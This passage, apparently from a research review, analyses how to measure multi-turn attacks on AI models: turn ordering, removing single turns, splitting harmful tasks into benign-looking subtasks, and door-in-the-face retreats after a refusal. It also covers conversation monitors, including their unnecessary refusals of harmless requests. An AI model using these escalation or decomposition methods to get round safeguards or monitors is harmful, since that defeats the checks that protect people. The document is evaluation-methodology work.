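The *PANDAS* result was preliminary, but a plausible reason for it is that each invented exchange was a complete question and answer, so shuffling the exchanges didn't disrupt any progression. Order could still have a large effect in conversations whose turns build on one another.

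The order of turns can also affect a system that monitors the conversation. In *THRD*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the history given to their detector of harmful conversations, and attack success rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama-3-8B. These differences are very small, and they concern how well the detector recognises an attack, not how readily the assistant complies.

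### How to test order on its own

A decisive test would fix the target request and the set of turns before it, and assign the order of those turns at random. Suppose the tester of the detective-novel assistant has five preparatory questions, about the setting, the characters, the doctor's movements, the clues and the insurance. The target request, "Who sank the ferry?", always comes last. The five earlier questions can be arranged in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

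Let d be the success rate of the direct ask, p(rising) the rate after the turns in rising order, and p̄ the average rate over all 120 orders. The total effect of the escalation then splits into two parts:

p(rising) − d = [p̄ − d] + [p(rising) − p̄].

The first bracket is the effect of including these five turns in an average order. The second is the advantage of the rising order over an average one, which should be zero if accumulation is correct. If the direct ask succeeds in 5% of attempts, the average order in 25% and the rising order in 40%, then 20 of the 35 percentage points gained come from the presence of the turns and 15 from their order.

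The first bracket still combines the effects of length and content. To separate them, the tester also needs the control with equally long turns about gift wrapping. If the irrelevant turns had no effect and the relevant ones raised the success rate equally in every order, the explanation would be content rather than accumulation or organisation.

The tester should name the rising order before seeing any results, ideally by asking several people to rank the questions by how close they come to the secret. Otherwise the tester might run all 120 orders and report the best. Suppose order has no effect, so every order has a true success rate of 25%. With 20 runs of each, the best of the 120 orders would probably still succeed in at least half its runs. But if the rising order is fixed in advance, it has only a 1 in 120 chance of coming first, ignoring ties.

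Ranking the five questions by boldness also lets the tester measure how much each order escalates, by counting how many of the ten pairs have the bolder question later. The count runs from 0 for a steadily falling order to 10 for a steadily rising one. If success increased with the count, that would be evidence that escalation itself matters. If success depended only on whether the question about the doctor came last, the effect would be due to that question's position.

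A tester doesn't need to run every order for every conversation. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 25% and 40% requires about 150 independent runs in each of two groups. The tester could compare the rising order with a fresh random order each time. They could also spread the runs over many sets of turns, because even a perfect experiment on one conversation about one novel would provide little evidence about other conversations.

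A balanced Latin square is another way to save runs. *StochasT* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, uses one to evaluate four-turn conversations in four orders:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Order B | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Order C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Order D | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Every turn appears once in each position and comes directly after every other turn exactly once. A red-team test could apply the same four orders to four preparatory turns and put the target request at the end of each order. With five preparatory turns, the same kind of balance takes ten orders, still far fewer than the 120 possible orders. However, the design balances only the effect of each turn on the next, so a test with four or ten orders may miss an attack that depends on three turns in a particular sequence.

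Every version of the test also needs repeated runs in an unchanged order. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) found that reordering the turns of artificial dialogues changed 8.5% to 18.5% of two models' answers, as measured by exact match. On other dialogue tasks, where language models judged whether the content had changed, the figure was 50% to 85%, depending on the judge and the model. A tester can't attribute such changes to order without knowing how often the same judge finds a change when the order stays the same.

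The study also had to set aside one benchmark because accuracy was only 0.7% even with the order unchanged. Vicuna and Mistral posed the opposite problem. Order can make little difference when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all succeed, so the tester should choose target requests that succeed some of the time.

Finally, the turns have to make sense in any position. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) trained models on dialogues with shuffled turns and found that shuffling hurt consistency mainly when later turns depended strongly on earlier ones. The experiment concerned training rather than safeguards, but the same dependence would spoil a permutation test. For example, "What did he do next?" has to become "What does the doctor do after dinner?" before it can be moved. This rewording makes the conversation less natural and may remove some of the continuity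 that makes real escalations work.

### Frozen or regenerated replies

When testers move a question, they can either move the assistant's original reply with it or have the assistant answer again in the new position. The choice changes what the test measures.

With frozen replies, all 120 transcripts contain the same text in different orders, and only the answer to the target request is new. The test therefore measures whether the order of a given text affects the final answer. *Not All Turns Matter* froze the history in this way when it removed single turns. Freezing also reduces the number of replies needed. Running 120 orders 20 times each takes 2,400 replies, compared with 14,400 if the assistant answers all six messages every time.

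Freezing the replies can, however, create histories the assistant would never have produced. Suppose the assistant will describe the doctor's movements after three innocent questions about the plot but would refuse to do so at the start. If the tester moves that question to first place and keeps the old reply, the transcript shows the assistant answering a question it would have refused. If badly ordered attacks fail mainly because of early refusals, the frozen test removes the main reason order matters.

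With regenerated replies, the refusal would appear in the transcript and could affect everything after it. Regeneration measures what a user would get by asking the questions in that order, which is usually what a developer wants to know. But the transcripts no longer contain the same text. One order may lead to five long answers and another to three answers and two short refusals, so a difference in success could come from the length or content of the replies as well as from the order of the questions. Regeneration therefore measures the full effect of the user's chosen order but can't distinguish accumulation from organisation.

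Running both versions is more informative than running either alone. If order matters with regenerated replies but not with frozen ones, the effect probably comes from the assistant's intermediate replies, and a developer could focus on how the assistant handles the intermediate requests. If order matters in both versions, it affects how the model treats the target request even when the text of the turns is identical. The difference between the two results isn't an exact measure of the replies' contribution, because a frozen reply that is out of place can have its own effect.

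The origin of the frozen replies also matters. If the assistant wrote them during a conversation in rising order, every other order will contain small mismatches, such as "as I mentioned above" in the first reply. The rising order could then do better because it is the only coherent one. One remedy is to collect each reply in a separate new conversation, so that no order has this advantage. Another is to produce complete conversations in several orders, shuffle the turns in each, and check whether the rising order still does better when the replies were written in a different order.

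Even a well-run permutation test covers only scripted conversations, because an adaptive attacker has no fixed set of messages to reorder. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, which allowed seven turns per attempt, an attacker with one fixed plan succeeded for 54% of the targets on GPT-4o and 27% on Gemini 3.1 Flash. An attacker that could choose among several plans in response to the conversation reached 82% and 47%. The second attacker had more plans as well as more freedom, so the gain doesn't come from adaptation alone. But it suggests that even a script in its best order could understate what an attacker can do by choosing each message based on the last reply.

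## What do the intermediate requests contribute?

An intermediate request can help an attacker by changing how the assistant reads the target request or by obtaining part of the prohibited content. In the detective-novel example, a long exchange about clues and themes may make "Who sank the ferry?" look like one more question from someone who has finished the book, although the exchange itself reveals none of the ending. The questions about the engine-room key, the swimming and the insurance each obtain part of the ending. Some requests do both. The answer about the doctor's movements on the night of the sinking reveals part of the ending and also makes the next question seem natural.

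Changing one earlier message can change the answer to a later request. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday safety problems, tested this on 60 cases by editing one earlier user message and keeping the final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies the same. In one case, the user's garage has a clearance of 2.10 metres, and the edit changes the height of their vehicle from 2.26 to 2.00 metres. GPT-6 Sol went along with the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the history contained the danger and in 85.0% when the edit removed it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rates were 3.3% and 73.3%.

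The models were right to answer differently, since the vehicle fits in only one of the two versions. But an attacker can exploit the same reliance on earlier messages by supplying ones that make a harmful request look legitimate. *DailySafe* doesn't measure how easily that works, though it suggests that an assistant can't protect itself by ignoring earlier messages, because it would then also miss relevant details such as the low ceiling.

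### Why scoring only the last reply misses the parts

The simplest option that Zhang and colleagues describe is a judge who reads only the final reply. This is adequate when the earlier requests only prepare for the last one, because any prohibited content should then appear in the answer to the target request. But such a judge can miss content that the tester collects piece by piece across several replies, as with the key, the swimming and the insurance.

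The judge has to compare the combined content of the three replies with the ending, rather than score each reply separately, because each might contain only a third of the ending.

The judge should also count only what the assistant added. If the tester's messages or the book's cover already mention the insurance, the assistant hasn't revealed the motive by repeating it.

### Removing one turn at a time

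To find out which turns prepared the way for a harmful answer, a tester can remove one and see whether the answer changes. *Not All Turns Matter* does this with a leave-one-turn-out test:

1. Take a finished conversation and record whether the judge scored the final reply as harmful.
2. Remove one earlier turn, meaning both the user's message and the assistant's reply.
3. Keep the last user message and the other turns, and have the model write a new final reply.
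4. Judge the new reply and compare the result with the original one.

The researchers labelled 47.1% of the turns in successful attacks critical, meaning the final reply became harmless when one was removed. The other 52.9% were redundant, meaning the reply was still harmful when one was removed. In failed attacks, removing a turn changed the outcome for only 5.9% of the turns.

The researchers also concluded that a turn's effect depended on its position and on the model. For example, successful conversations with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, had milder early messages than those with Qwen2.5-7B. These conclusions are less certain than the removal rates because they come from the observational comparison of successful and failed attacks discussed earlier.

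A turn's position may matter less on ordinary tasks. In their experiments with edited assistant replies, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time and found almost no correlation (−0.005) between the size of the effect and the reply's distance from the final message. If the same is true of attacks, a turn's position would matter because of how the turn fits the conversation at that point, not simply because models give more weight to recent text.

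A turn labeled "redundant" can still contribute to the attack. Suppose the question about the alibi and the question about the insurance would each be enough to get the doctor's name. Removing either one leaves the other, so the test labels both redundant, although removing both would make the attack fail. If the attack instead needs both questions, each counts as critical, even though neither achieves anything alone. The 47.1% is therefore not the share of an attack's success that comes from its critical turns.

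The test also rarely detects turns that supply part of the content. If the reader learned about the key in the second turn, removing that turn may leave the final reply unchanged. The turn would then count as redundant even though it revealed a third of the ending.

### The missing baseline

The leave-one-turn-out test compares one original reply with one new reply. Two replies can differ by chance even when the history is the same, so the test needs a baseline for how often this happens.

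Suppose an unchanged history produces a harmful reply 60% of the time. The tester starts with conversations in which the final reply was harmful, removes a turn that has no effect, and draws a new reply. The new reply will be harmless 40% of the time, and the tester will then wrongly label the removed turn critical. In a conversation with four earlier turns, all irrelevant, the chance that at least one gets the label is 87% (1 − 0.6⁴).

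More generally, let p be the probability of a harmful reply with the history unchanged, and q the probability after removal. The average effect of removal is p − q. The published result gives q (52.9%) but not p. The table shows how the interpretation depends on p.

| Harmful replies with the history unchanged (p) | Turns labelled critical by redrawing alone | Drop actually due to removal (p − q) |
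|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 47.1 points |
| 90% | 10% | 37.1 points |
| 60% | 40% | 7.1 points |

The same problem affects the failed conversations. If their unchanged histories would produce a harmful reply 5.9% of the time, there is no reason to think the removed turns had made the attack less likely to succeed.

The true baseline was probably well above 60%, because *Not All Turns Matter* ran the target models at temperature 0, the least random setting. Some variation remains even at that setting. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful single prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Between 5% and 12% of the prompts received different labels across five runs at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1. Some of this variation came from the judge. A label is also more likely to change somewhere in five runs than between two,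 so a single redraw would change the label less often than these figures suggest.

On the other hand, the models consistently refused most of Larsen's prompts, and their responses were less stable on prompts they answered more often. Successful attacks may be closer to these borderline cases. The successful attacks in *Not All Turns Matter* are also a selected group, because each conversation ended as soon as a reply crossed the threshold for harm, and some replies may have crossed it by chance. Many of the critical turns probably did matter, but the 47.1% is best read as an upper estimate of the average effect.

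### Controls that would fix the test

The most important control is to resample the final reply without removing anything from the conversation. One resample per conversation is enough to correct the overall percentage if there are many conversations. With 500 conversations and a true baseline of 60%, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

Labelling a particular turn requires sampling many more replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%, a tester needs about 95 replies with the turn and 95 without it. A five-turn conversation has four turns to remove, so testing all of them would take about 475 replies, including the shared baseline. The tester should then report the difference between the two rates for each turn, rather than a label based on one reply.

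Li and colleagues also applied their rerun control to single replies on harmless tasks. They compared 219 edits on Qwen3-14B with reruns that kept the original reply. The edited version did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and the same in 127. The average gain was just 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, so counting only the 57 improvements would have greatly oversimplified the result.

A second control is to remove something that shouldn't matter, because any deletion can make a conversation less coherent. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) examines 182 conversations that an automated process had labelled unsafe. When the researchers regenerated the assistant's replies without deleting any text, one judge found 99 of the final replies unsafe and another found 51. Part of the drop from 182 probably reflects mistakes in the original labels, since both human annotators considered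 only 117 of the conversations at least partly unsafe.

Subramanian and colleagues then deleted 15% of the user's words from the conversations that were still unsafe. Deleting the words that their model had identified as most responsible made 84.3% of the final replies safe, according to the first judge, but deleting the same number of random words made 49.5% safe. The choice of words accounts for about 35 points, and the rest could come from chance or general damage to the conversation. The target models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B, are old, and deleting scattered words is different from removing a whole turn. Still, random deletion had such a large effect that a removal test without this control is hard to interpret.

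As another safeguard when building their training data, Subramanian and colleagues replayed each conversation under fixed settings and discarded any trial in which the unedited version didn't exactly reproduce the original. This removes the noise from resampling, but it shows only whether a turn mattered to one particular reply, not how much it changed the probability of a harmful one.

### Decomposition without a shared history

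Decomposition can work even when the assistant has no memory of the earlier requests. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this on AI agents with tools such as databases, file storage and messaging. Their benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks, and each agent received every task once whole and once as a series of about six subtasks. They cleared the conversation between subtasks, so an earlier request couldn't change how the agent read a later one. Only the agent's changes to files and other systems carried over.

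The researchers scored the final state of these systems, which avoids the problem with judging only the last reply. An attack succeeded only if it met every condition for the complete task, such as a particular row appearing in a database. (Language models judged some of the less clear-cut conditions.)

Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks given whole. When the tasks came in parts, they refused at least one part in 5.5% to 16.6% of cases. Their success rates rose from at most 2.8% to between 42.7% and 68.3%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks in either form, and its success rate rose from 15.7% to 32.0%.

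Because the history was empty each time, gradual persuasion can't explain these results. However, splitting a task also makes it easier to carry out, so not all of the increase in success comes from weaker safeguards. Even with its refusals removed, Llama-3.1-8B never completed a whole task. The refusal rates are better evidence about safeguards, and they fell sharply for all seven agents. Most of the remaining failures on the decomposed tasks were mistakes in execution, so more capable agents could succeed more often even if their safeguards stayed the same.

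Three safety classifiers, given each subtask on its own, also labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign. Still, with six subtasks per task, if a classifier's decisions were independent across subtasks, it would flag at least one subtask in about 17% of tasks.

People often split legitimate work into smaller requests, so a filter that treated every divided task as suspicious would flag legitimate work too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) therefore tests monitors on 582 harmful decompositions and 583 benign ones.

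A tester can use the same idea to separate the two roles of an intermediate request in a chat. They could ask about the key, the swimming and the insurance in a single conversation, then ask each question again in its own new conversation, and have the judge read the three answers together each time. If the ending leaks equally often both ways, the shared history contributed nothing and the leaks came from combining the answers. If it leaks more often in the single conversation, the earlier turns also made the later answers easier to get. It could even leak less often there, because an assistant that sees all three questions is more likely to notice where they lead.

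### How several useful answers add up to harm

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) studies decomposition within a single conversation. It uses "harm amplification" to mean that an assistant enables a malicious user to do more than they could alone, for example by supplying missing expertise or producing harmful material in bulk.

The benchmark's scenarios came from two existing collections of requests, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened. To qualify, a scenario had to require more help than a web search could provide, lead to something usable rather than general information, and involve at least three distinct stages of work. The model rewrote scenarios that failed when it could do so naturally, and screening removed a quarter of the malicious requests. Of the 432 malicious scenarios in the final benchmark, 242 were rewrites.

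Claude then turned each scenario into a plan, and people checked the results. The malicious plans had 4.2 steps on average. Every step had to contribute to the final product, so none could serve only to set the scene or make the assistant less cautious. This rule makes the study mainly a test of requests that supply parts. The rule can't exclude preparation entirely, since an assistant that has helped with two steps may respond differently to the third.

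For the evaluation, another model, Qwen3-14B, played the user. It followed the plan but adapted each message to the assistant's earlier replies. The single-turn comparison put the whole objective into one message. The table shows the share of 132 malicious scenarios in which a judge model, WildGuard, detected a harmful completion.

| Assistant | Single turn | Multi-turn | Multi-turn with monitor |
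|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 9.85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 0.76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% | 0.76% |

The increase from one turn to several is large for all three models. Unlike Cisco's comparison, this one uses the same objectives in both conditions, so a different mix of topics can't explain the gap. But as in Cisco's comparison, the multi-turn test gave the assistant more chances to produce something harmful. Repeating the single request as many times would show how much this mattered. The models are also small, and Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, so the rates don't represent the strongest assistants of late 2026.

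The harm score counts conversations that contain a harmful completion. It doesn't measure amplification directly, because it doesn't grade how much the combined answers would help the user. A conversation in which every answer looks harmless could score zero even if the answers together formed a dangerous plan, and a conversation with one harmful answer counts as much as one with a full set of them. The study shows that assistants help with stages of a project that they would refuse as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much more the user can do afterwards.

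### What the monitor costs ordinary users

Guo and colleagues also built a monitor called TrajSafe, a small model that reads the conversation before each reply. It either lets the assistant answer normally or adds an instruction for the assistant to ask about the user's purpose, leave out specific details, suggest a safer goal, or refuse. TrajSafe lowered the multi-turn harm scores to about the level of the single-turn scores (last column of the table).

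The researchers also tested the monitor on 146 harmless scenarios that looked risky. Unnecessary refusals rose from 8.90% to 11.64% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 21.23% to 21.92% for Qwen3-4B and from 12.33% to 15.07% for GPT-5-mini. These are increases of four, one and four conversations, so they could be due to chance. The monitor also made each turn take 34% longer with Llama-3.1-8B. One of the alternatives, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, was much worse for that model when it screened the user's messages. It left the harm score at 29.55%, raised unnecessary refusals to 55.48% and made each turn take 90% longer.

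Even a small increase in refusals can matter when most users mean no harm. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 risky-looking conversations with GPT-5-mini are malicious. At the measured rates, the monitor would prevent between one and two harmful completions and cause about 27 more refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the prevented harm is and how easily the other users can get their answer by explaining themselves.

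The monitor may also do less well outside this test. On scenarios from AgentHarm, which it wasn't trained on, it reduced Llama-3.1-8B's harm score from 73.08% to 15.38%, a large improvement but not a return to single-digit rates. The simulated user followed a plan and didn't try to defeat the monitor, but a real attacker might. TrajSafe also reads one conversation at a time, so it would receive only some of the requests in each conversation if someone spread them over several accounts, as Kothamasu and colleagues' test simulates.

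## What does an earlier refusal do to the next request?

When the assistant refuses an intermediate request, the refusal stays in the transcript. This could strengthen the safeguards, because a model that has just refused may refuse the next request too, to stay consistent. Cai (2026), in *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion*, calls this "refusal inertia", but Cai's experiments can't test it because they erase the target's memory after every message. A refusal could also help the user, because a smaller request may seem modest compared with the one the assistant refused.

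Til Jordan tested both possibilities in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, which borrows its design from the door-in-the-face experiments on people. In August 2026, nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 60 requests for a contentious judgement, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Each request asked for one pick and presented it as an opinion. The same request came last in four kinds of conversation:

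- **Direct ask:** the request stood alone.
- **Harmless warm-up:** the model first answered a factual question on the same subject, such as what services advertising agencies offer.
- **Retreat:** the model first received a much larger version, which asked it to rank every agency, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.
- **Unrelated refusal:** the model first received the large version of a different request, on another topic, so the final request wasn't a retreat from it.

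Jordan ran each conversation ten times and always kept the model's own first reply in the transcript. Two judge models, neither made by the target model's developer, scored the final reply without seeing the earlier turns. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges classified it that way. The table shows the results for the first three conditions.

| Model | Direct ask (%) | After warm-up (%) | After retreat (%) | Retreat minus direct ask (points) |
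|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 | +36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 32.3 | +25.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 37.0 | +16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 17.3 | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0 | 11.5 | 51.2 | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2 | 3.7 | 12.0 | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 | −15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −23.0 |

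The retreat clearly helped on four of the nine models and hurt on three. The differences for the other two, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, could be chance. The average gain across all nine is about 5 points, but hardly any model's result was close to that.

Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro granted similar shares of the direct requests, so their starting points don't explain why the retreat had opposite effects on them. On 29 of the 60 requests, the retreat raised Opus 5's compliance and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and it did the reverse on none.

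All four clear gains were on Anthropic models, but Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, moved the other way. Capability doesn't explain the split either, since Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.5 and gained less. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 models behave when a user pushes them, found that the way a model holds its position depends on its vendor. Jordan's results loosely fit that finding, despite Haiku 4.5.

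The choice of requests may have favoured Opus 5. Jordan kept only requests that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four trials, so they were borderline for that model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already at its compliance ceiling on 26 of the 60 requests when asked directly, so a retreat could not raise its compliance on those. But on the other 34, the retreat lowered its compliance by 13.5 points.

### Sixty requests, not six hundred conversations

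Each rate in the table comes from 600 conversations, but the evidence is thinner than that number suggests, because the effect of a retreat varied greatly from request to request. Let s be the standard deviation of the true effect between requests, e the chance variation in the effect measured from one run, n the number of requests and r the number of repeats. The approximate 95% margin of error is then

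1.96 × √((s² + e²/r)/n).

Repeating requests shrinks only the second term. On Opus 5, s was 31.2 points, so with 60 requests the margin couldn't fall below 7.9 points however often Jordan repeated them. One run of each request would have given a margin of 12.9 points, and ten runs gave 8.6. With ten runs of each request, increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60 cut the margin from 19.4 points to 8.7. A red team with a fixed number of conversations should therefore usually use them for more target requests rather than more repeats.

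The margin also covers only requests of this kind. All 60 came from one English template, and language models helped write them, so the results may not hold for other requests.

### A harmless first question lowered compliance

The drop after a warm-up ranged from 3.7 to 34.5 points across the nine models, and was 17.8 points when Jordan pooled them. The two models without a statistically significant drop, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, started so low that they could hardly drop further.

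The measured effect of a retreat depends on the baseline. On Haiku 4.5, compliance after a retreat was 13.8%, which is 16.0 points lower than with the direct ask but higher than the 0.3% after a warm-up. Jordan found that switching to the warm-up as the baseline would change the conclusion for five of the nine models. Both comparisons are valid. The direct ask shows whether a user gains anything by making the larger request first, while the warm-up, which also has two turns, shows how a declined request compares with an answered one.

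It isn't clear why a harmless question had this effect. Perhaps a factual opening leads the model to treat the next question as factual too, and to answer that there isn't enough evidence to single out one agency. Jordan's experiment doesn't test that explanation. The effect also seems specific to these requests. On a second set, drawn from public benchmarks, a warm-up made no difference or raised compliance slightly. *ALTSTEER* (2026) found a similarly small effect inside a model. When a harmless related question and its answer came before a harmful prompt, the share of prompts that triggered an internal refusal signal fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. Testers therefore can't assume that a harmless opening turn has no effect, or that its effect will go in a particular direction.

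### Separating the refusal from the retreat

A retreat combines two things, since the model has just declined something and the new request is a smaller version of it. The unrelated refusal has only the first of these, so the total effect splits in two:

retreat − direct ask = (unrelated refusal − direct ask) + (retreat − unrelated refusal).

The table shows this for five of the models. The rates for the direct ask and the retreat differ from the earlier ones by up to about 2 points, probably because Jordan reran those conditions for this comparison. The small differences suggest that the main results are stable from run to run.

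| Model | Direct ask (%) | Unrelated refusal (%) | Retreat (%) | Effect of the unrelated refusal | Added by the retreat | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 27.2 | 44.0 | 65.5 | +16.8 | +21.5 | +38.3 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 36.3 | −6.5 | +22.8 | +16.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 30.8 | 0.3 | 12.7 | −30.5 | +12.3 | −18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2 | 35.3 | 41.2 | −23.8 | +5.8 | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | −25.8 | +0.7 | −25.2 |

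The retreat itself raised compliance on both Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. The total effects went in opposite directions because an unrelated refusal raised compliance by 16.8 points on Opus 5 but nearly eliminated it on Haiku 4.5, where the retreat recovered less than half of the loss.

The retreat itself raised compliance on all nine models, and the increase was statistically significant on seven. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is nearly uninformative, because compliance was close to zero in both conditions. An unrelated refusal raised compliance on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, had no clear effect on Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and lowered it on the other five.

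The first part of the split includes any effect of changing the subject as well as the effect of refusing, because the unrelated condition also changes the subject between the two requests. That change might lower compliance even if the model had granted the first request. Jordan points out that the design lacks the control needed to check this, in which the model first answers an unrelated harmless question.

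The models also didn't always refuse the large request. Opus 5 fully refused it in 57.5% of the retreat conversations. In many others it gave a partial answer, and when Jordan read 15 of its replies, four contained the complete ranking. After a full refusal, Opus 5 granted the smaller request 42.3% of the time. After any other reply, it granted the request at least 97% of the time. Some of the 65.8% therefore comes from conversations in which Opus 5 had already supplied a ranking and only had to repeat the top entry. The smaller request would then be an ordinary follow-up question rather than a successful retreat from a refusal.

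The gain is still there when the comparison includes only full refusals. It was 33.7 points over the direct ask for the same requests, or 27.0 if requests that Opus 5 refused more often get more weight. Subtracting the overall direct-ask rate of 29.3% from 42.3% gives only 13 points, apparently because the full refusals came mostly from requests that Opus 5 rarely granted in the first place.

Partial answers could also inflate the retreat's measured contribution, because a partial ranking of advertising agencies helps with the next question if it is about advertising agencies but not if it is about funeral providers. Excluding conversations in which the model hadn't declined the first request changed the retreat's contribution by at most 3.7 points on any model. However, Jordan's usual rule for this check counts partial answers as declined, so the check may not fully rule out this inflation.

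### Why the retreat might help

Jordan suggests that a model tends to continue the policy stated in its own refusal, so its response to the next request depends on how much that refusal covers. If Opus 5 declines to rank agencies because nobody could know the objectively correct order, that objection doesn't apply to a request for one opinion, and Opus 5 can grant it without contradicting itself. A refusal based on harm, however, still covers a request for a smaller amount of the same thing.

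The refusals fit this account. Two AI coders read the refusals of direct asks and agreed that 53 of the 60 rested on a lack of knowledge, but did not agree that any rested on the request being wrong. Opus 5 also ended 90.1% of its replies to the large request by offering to do something else, compared with 66.2% for Haiku 4.5. But the offers may accompany success without causing it. In a separate set of conversations, an offer that already covered the smaller request predicted success, but the link disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the request asked for and whether the model had actually refused the first one. Planting the same refusal in the history with and without an offer would test this directly.

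It's also possible that models comply less because they recognise the tactic. None of the 5,400 replies that followed a retreat mentioned persuasion or a compliance tactic, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, since a reply needn't mention everything that influenced it. All of these explanations are inferred from behaviour. Eight of the nine models are closed systems whose names don't refer to a fixed version, so a company could change one without notice and a later test might give a different result.

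### Usable content and explanations

The 36.5-point gain disappeared when Jordan tested requests from public benchmarks. For each of six models, Jordan looked for requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, which gave 399 model-request pairs. No model gained significantly from the retreat. The largest gain was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini, and Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points. Opus 5 had only 30 suitable requests, each run once per condition, so its drop could easily be due to chance.

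The refused benchmark requests and the constructed requests differ in what they ask for. Some requests ask for usable content, meaning something the user could act on or send, such as instructions, code or a finished message. Others ask only for an explanation or opinion. For example, a fake hotel review is usable content, whereas an account of how fake reviews influence travellers is an explanation. Among the refused benchmark requests that both of Jordan's classifiers labelled the same way, 91.7% asked for usable content. All 60 constructed requests asked for an opinion.

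To test whether this difference causes the refusals, Jordan had models rewrite requests for usable content as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The target model received each of the 265 suitable rewrites four times as a direct ask and never refused 263 of them. That number drops to 257 if disputes between the judges also count against a rewrite.

Some improvement would have happened without rewriting, because a model refused the originals only some of the time. A request that it refuses half the time still gets four answers in a row 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Using each original's record of refusals, Jordan calculated that about 29 of the 265 would have passed if rewriting had changed nothing. The gap between 29 and 263 is far too large to be chance.

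The rewrites changed both the wording and the kind of answer requested, and Jordan didn't run a control that rephrased each request but still asked for usable content. Rewording alone seems unlikely to have removed nearly every refusal, but the control would settle it. The rewrites also covered only benign and controversial requests, so the result doesn't show that models will explain any topic, however dangerous.

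The result is consistent with how OpenAI says it trains its models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that focuses on whether the output is safe and teaches models to offer cautions, relevant information and safe alternatives instead of a flat refusal. A model trained this way should be sensitive to what its answer would contain.

The rewriting experiment shows what models refuse, but it doesn't show that a retreat works better for explanations, because the models answered the rewrites when asked directly and there was nothing for a retreat to improve. The evidence on that question is weaker. On a set of benchmark requests that Jordan's classifiers labelled without seeing the results, the retreat raised compliance by 20.5 points for explanations and opinions and lowered it by 11.7 points for usable content, but each cell had a single run. Pooling all 39 suitable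 requests for explanations or opinions gave a gain of only 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +17.7. A retreat may help only when the request is for an explanation or opinion, but that isn't sufficient, since the retreat backfired on three models even when every request asked for an opinion.

The distinction affects how a red team scores a conversation. The judge has to compare the reply with the content the test set out to obtain, not with the smaller request the user ended up making. Suppose the assistant for the detective novel refuses to name the culprit, and the user then asks how mystery writers usually hide one. If the assistant answers, a careless judge might record that the retreat got past the safeguard, even though the reply is only a general explanation and doesn't reveal the ending.

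The tester also needs to know what produced the refusal. When Jordan sent Opus 5 all 7,664 benchmark prompts, the model wrote 790 refusals, and a separate filter run by Anthropic stopped 794 prompts. Counting both as refusals by the model would mix two systems that may respond very differently to a conversation's history.

### Why a refused opening predicts a failed attack

An earlier study, *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025), seems to show that a refusal protects the rest of the conversation. Singhania and colleagues ran automated five-turn attacks in seven languages on six models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2. They counted an attack as successful if any of the five replies was unsafe. Overall, 54.7% of attacks succeeded, but only 6.6% did when the target refused the opening request, which happened in 29%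 of conversations. They conclude that a first refusal makes an attack harder because the refusal remains in the context until the end.

Part of the gap comes from the way success was counted. A conversation that opens with a refusal can't succeed on the first turn, whereas 30.5% of all conversations did. A fairer comparison leaves out those early successes. About 40% of conversations began with a reply that was neither a refusal nor unsafe, and the published rates imply that roughly 55% of these succeeded later. The remaining gap, between 55% and 6.6%, is still very large, and the counting rule doesn't explain it.

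The main problem is that the refusals were not assigned at random. A request that is harder to get answered is more likely both to be refused at the start and to fail later, so an early refusal could predict failure without causing it.

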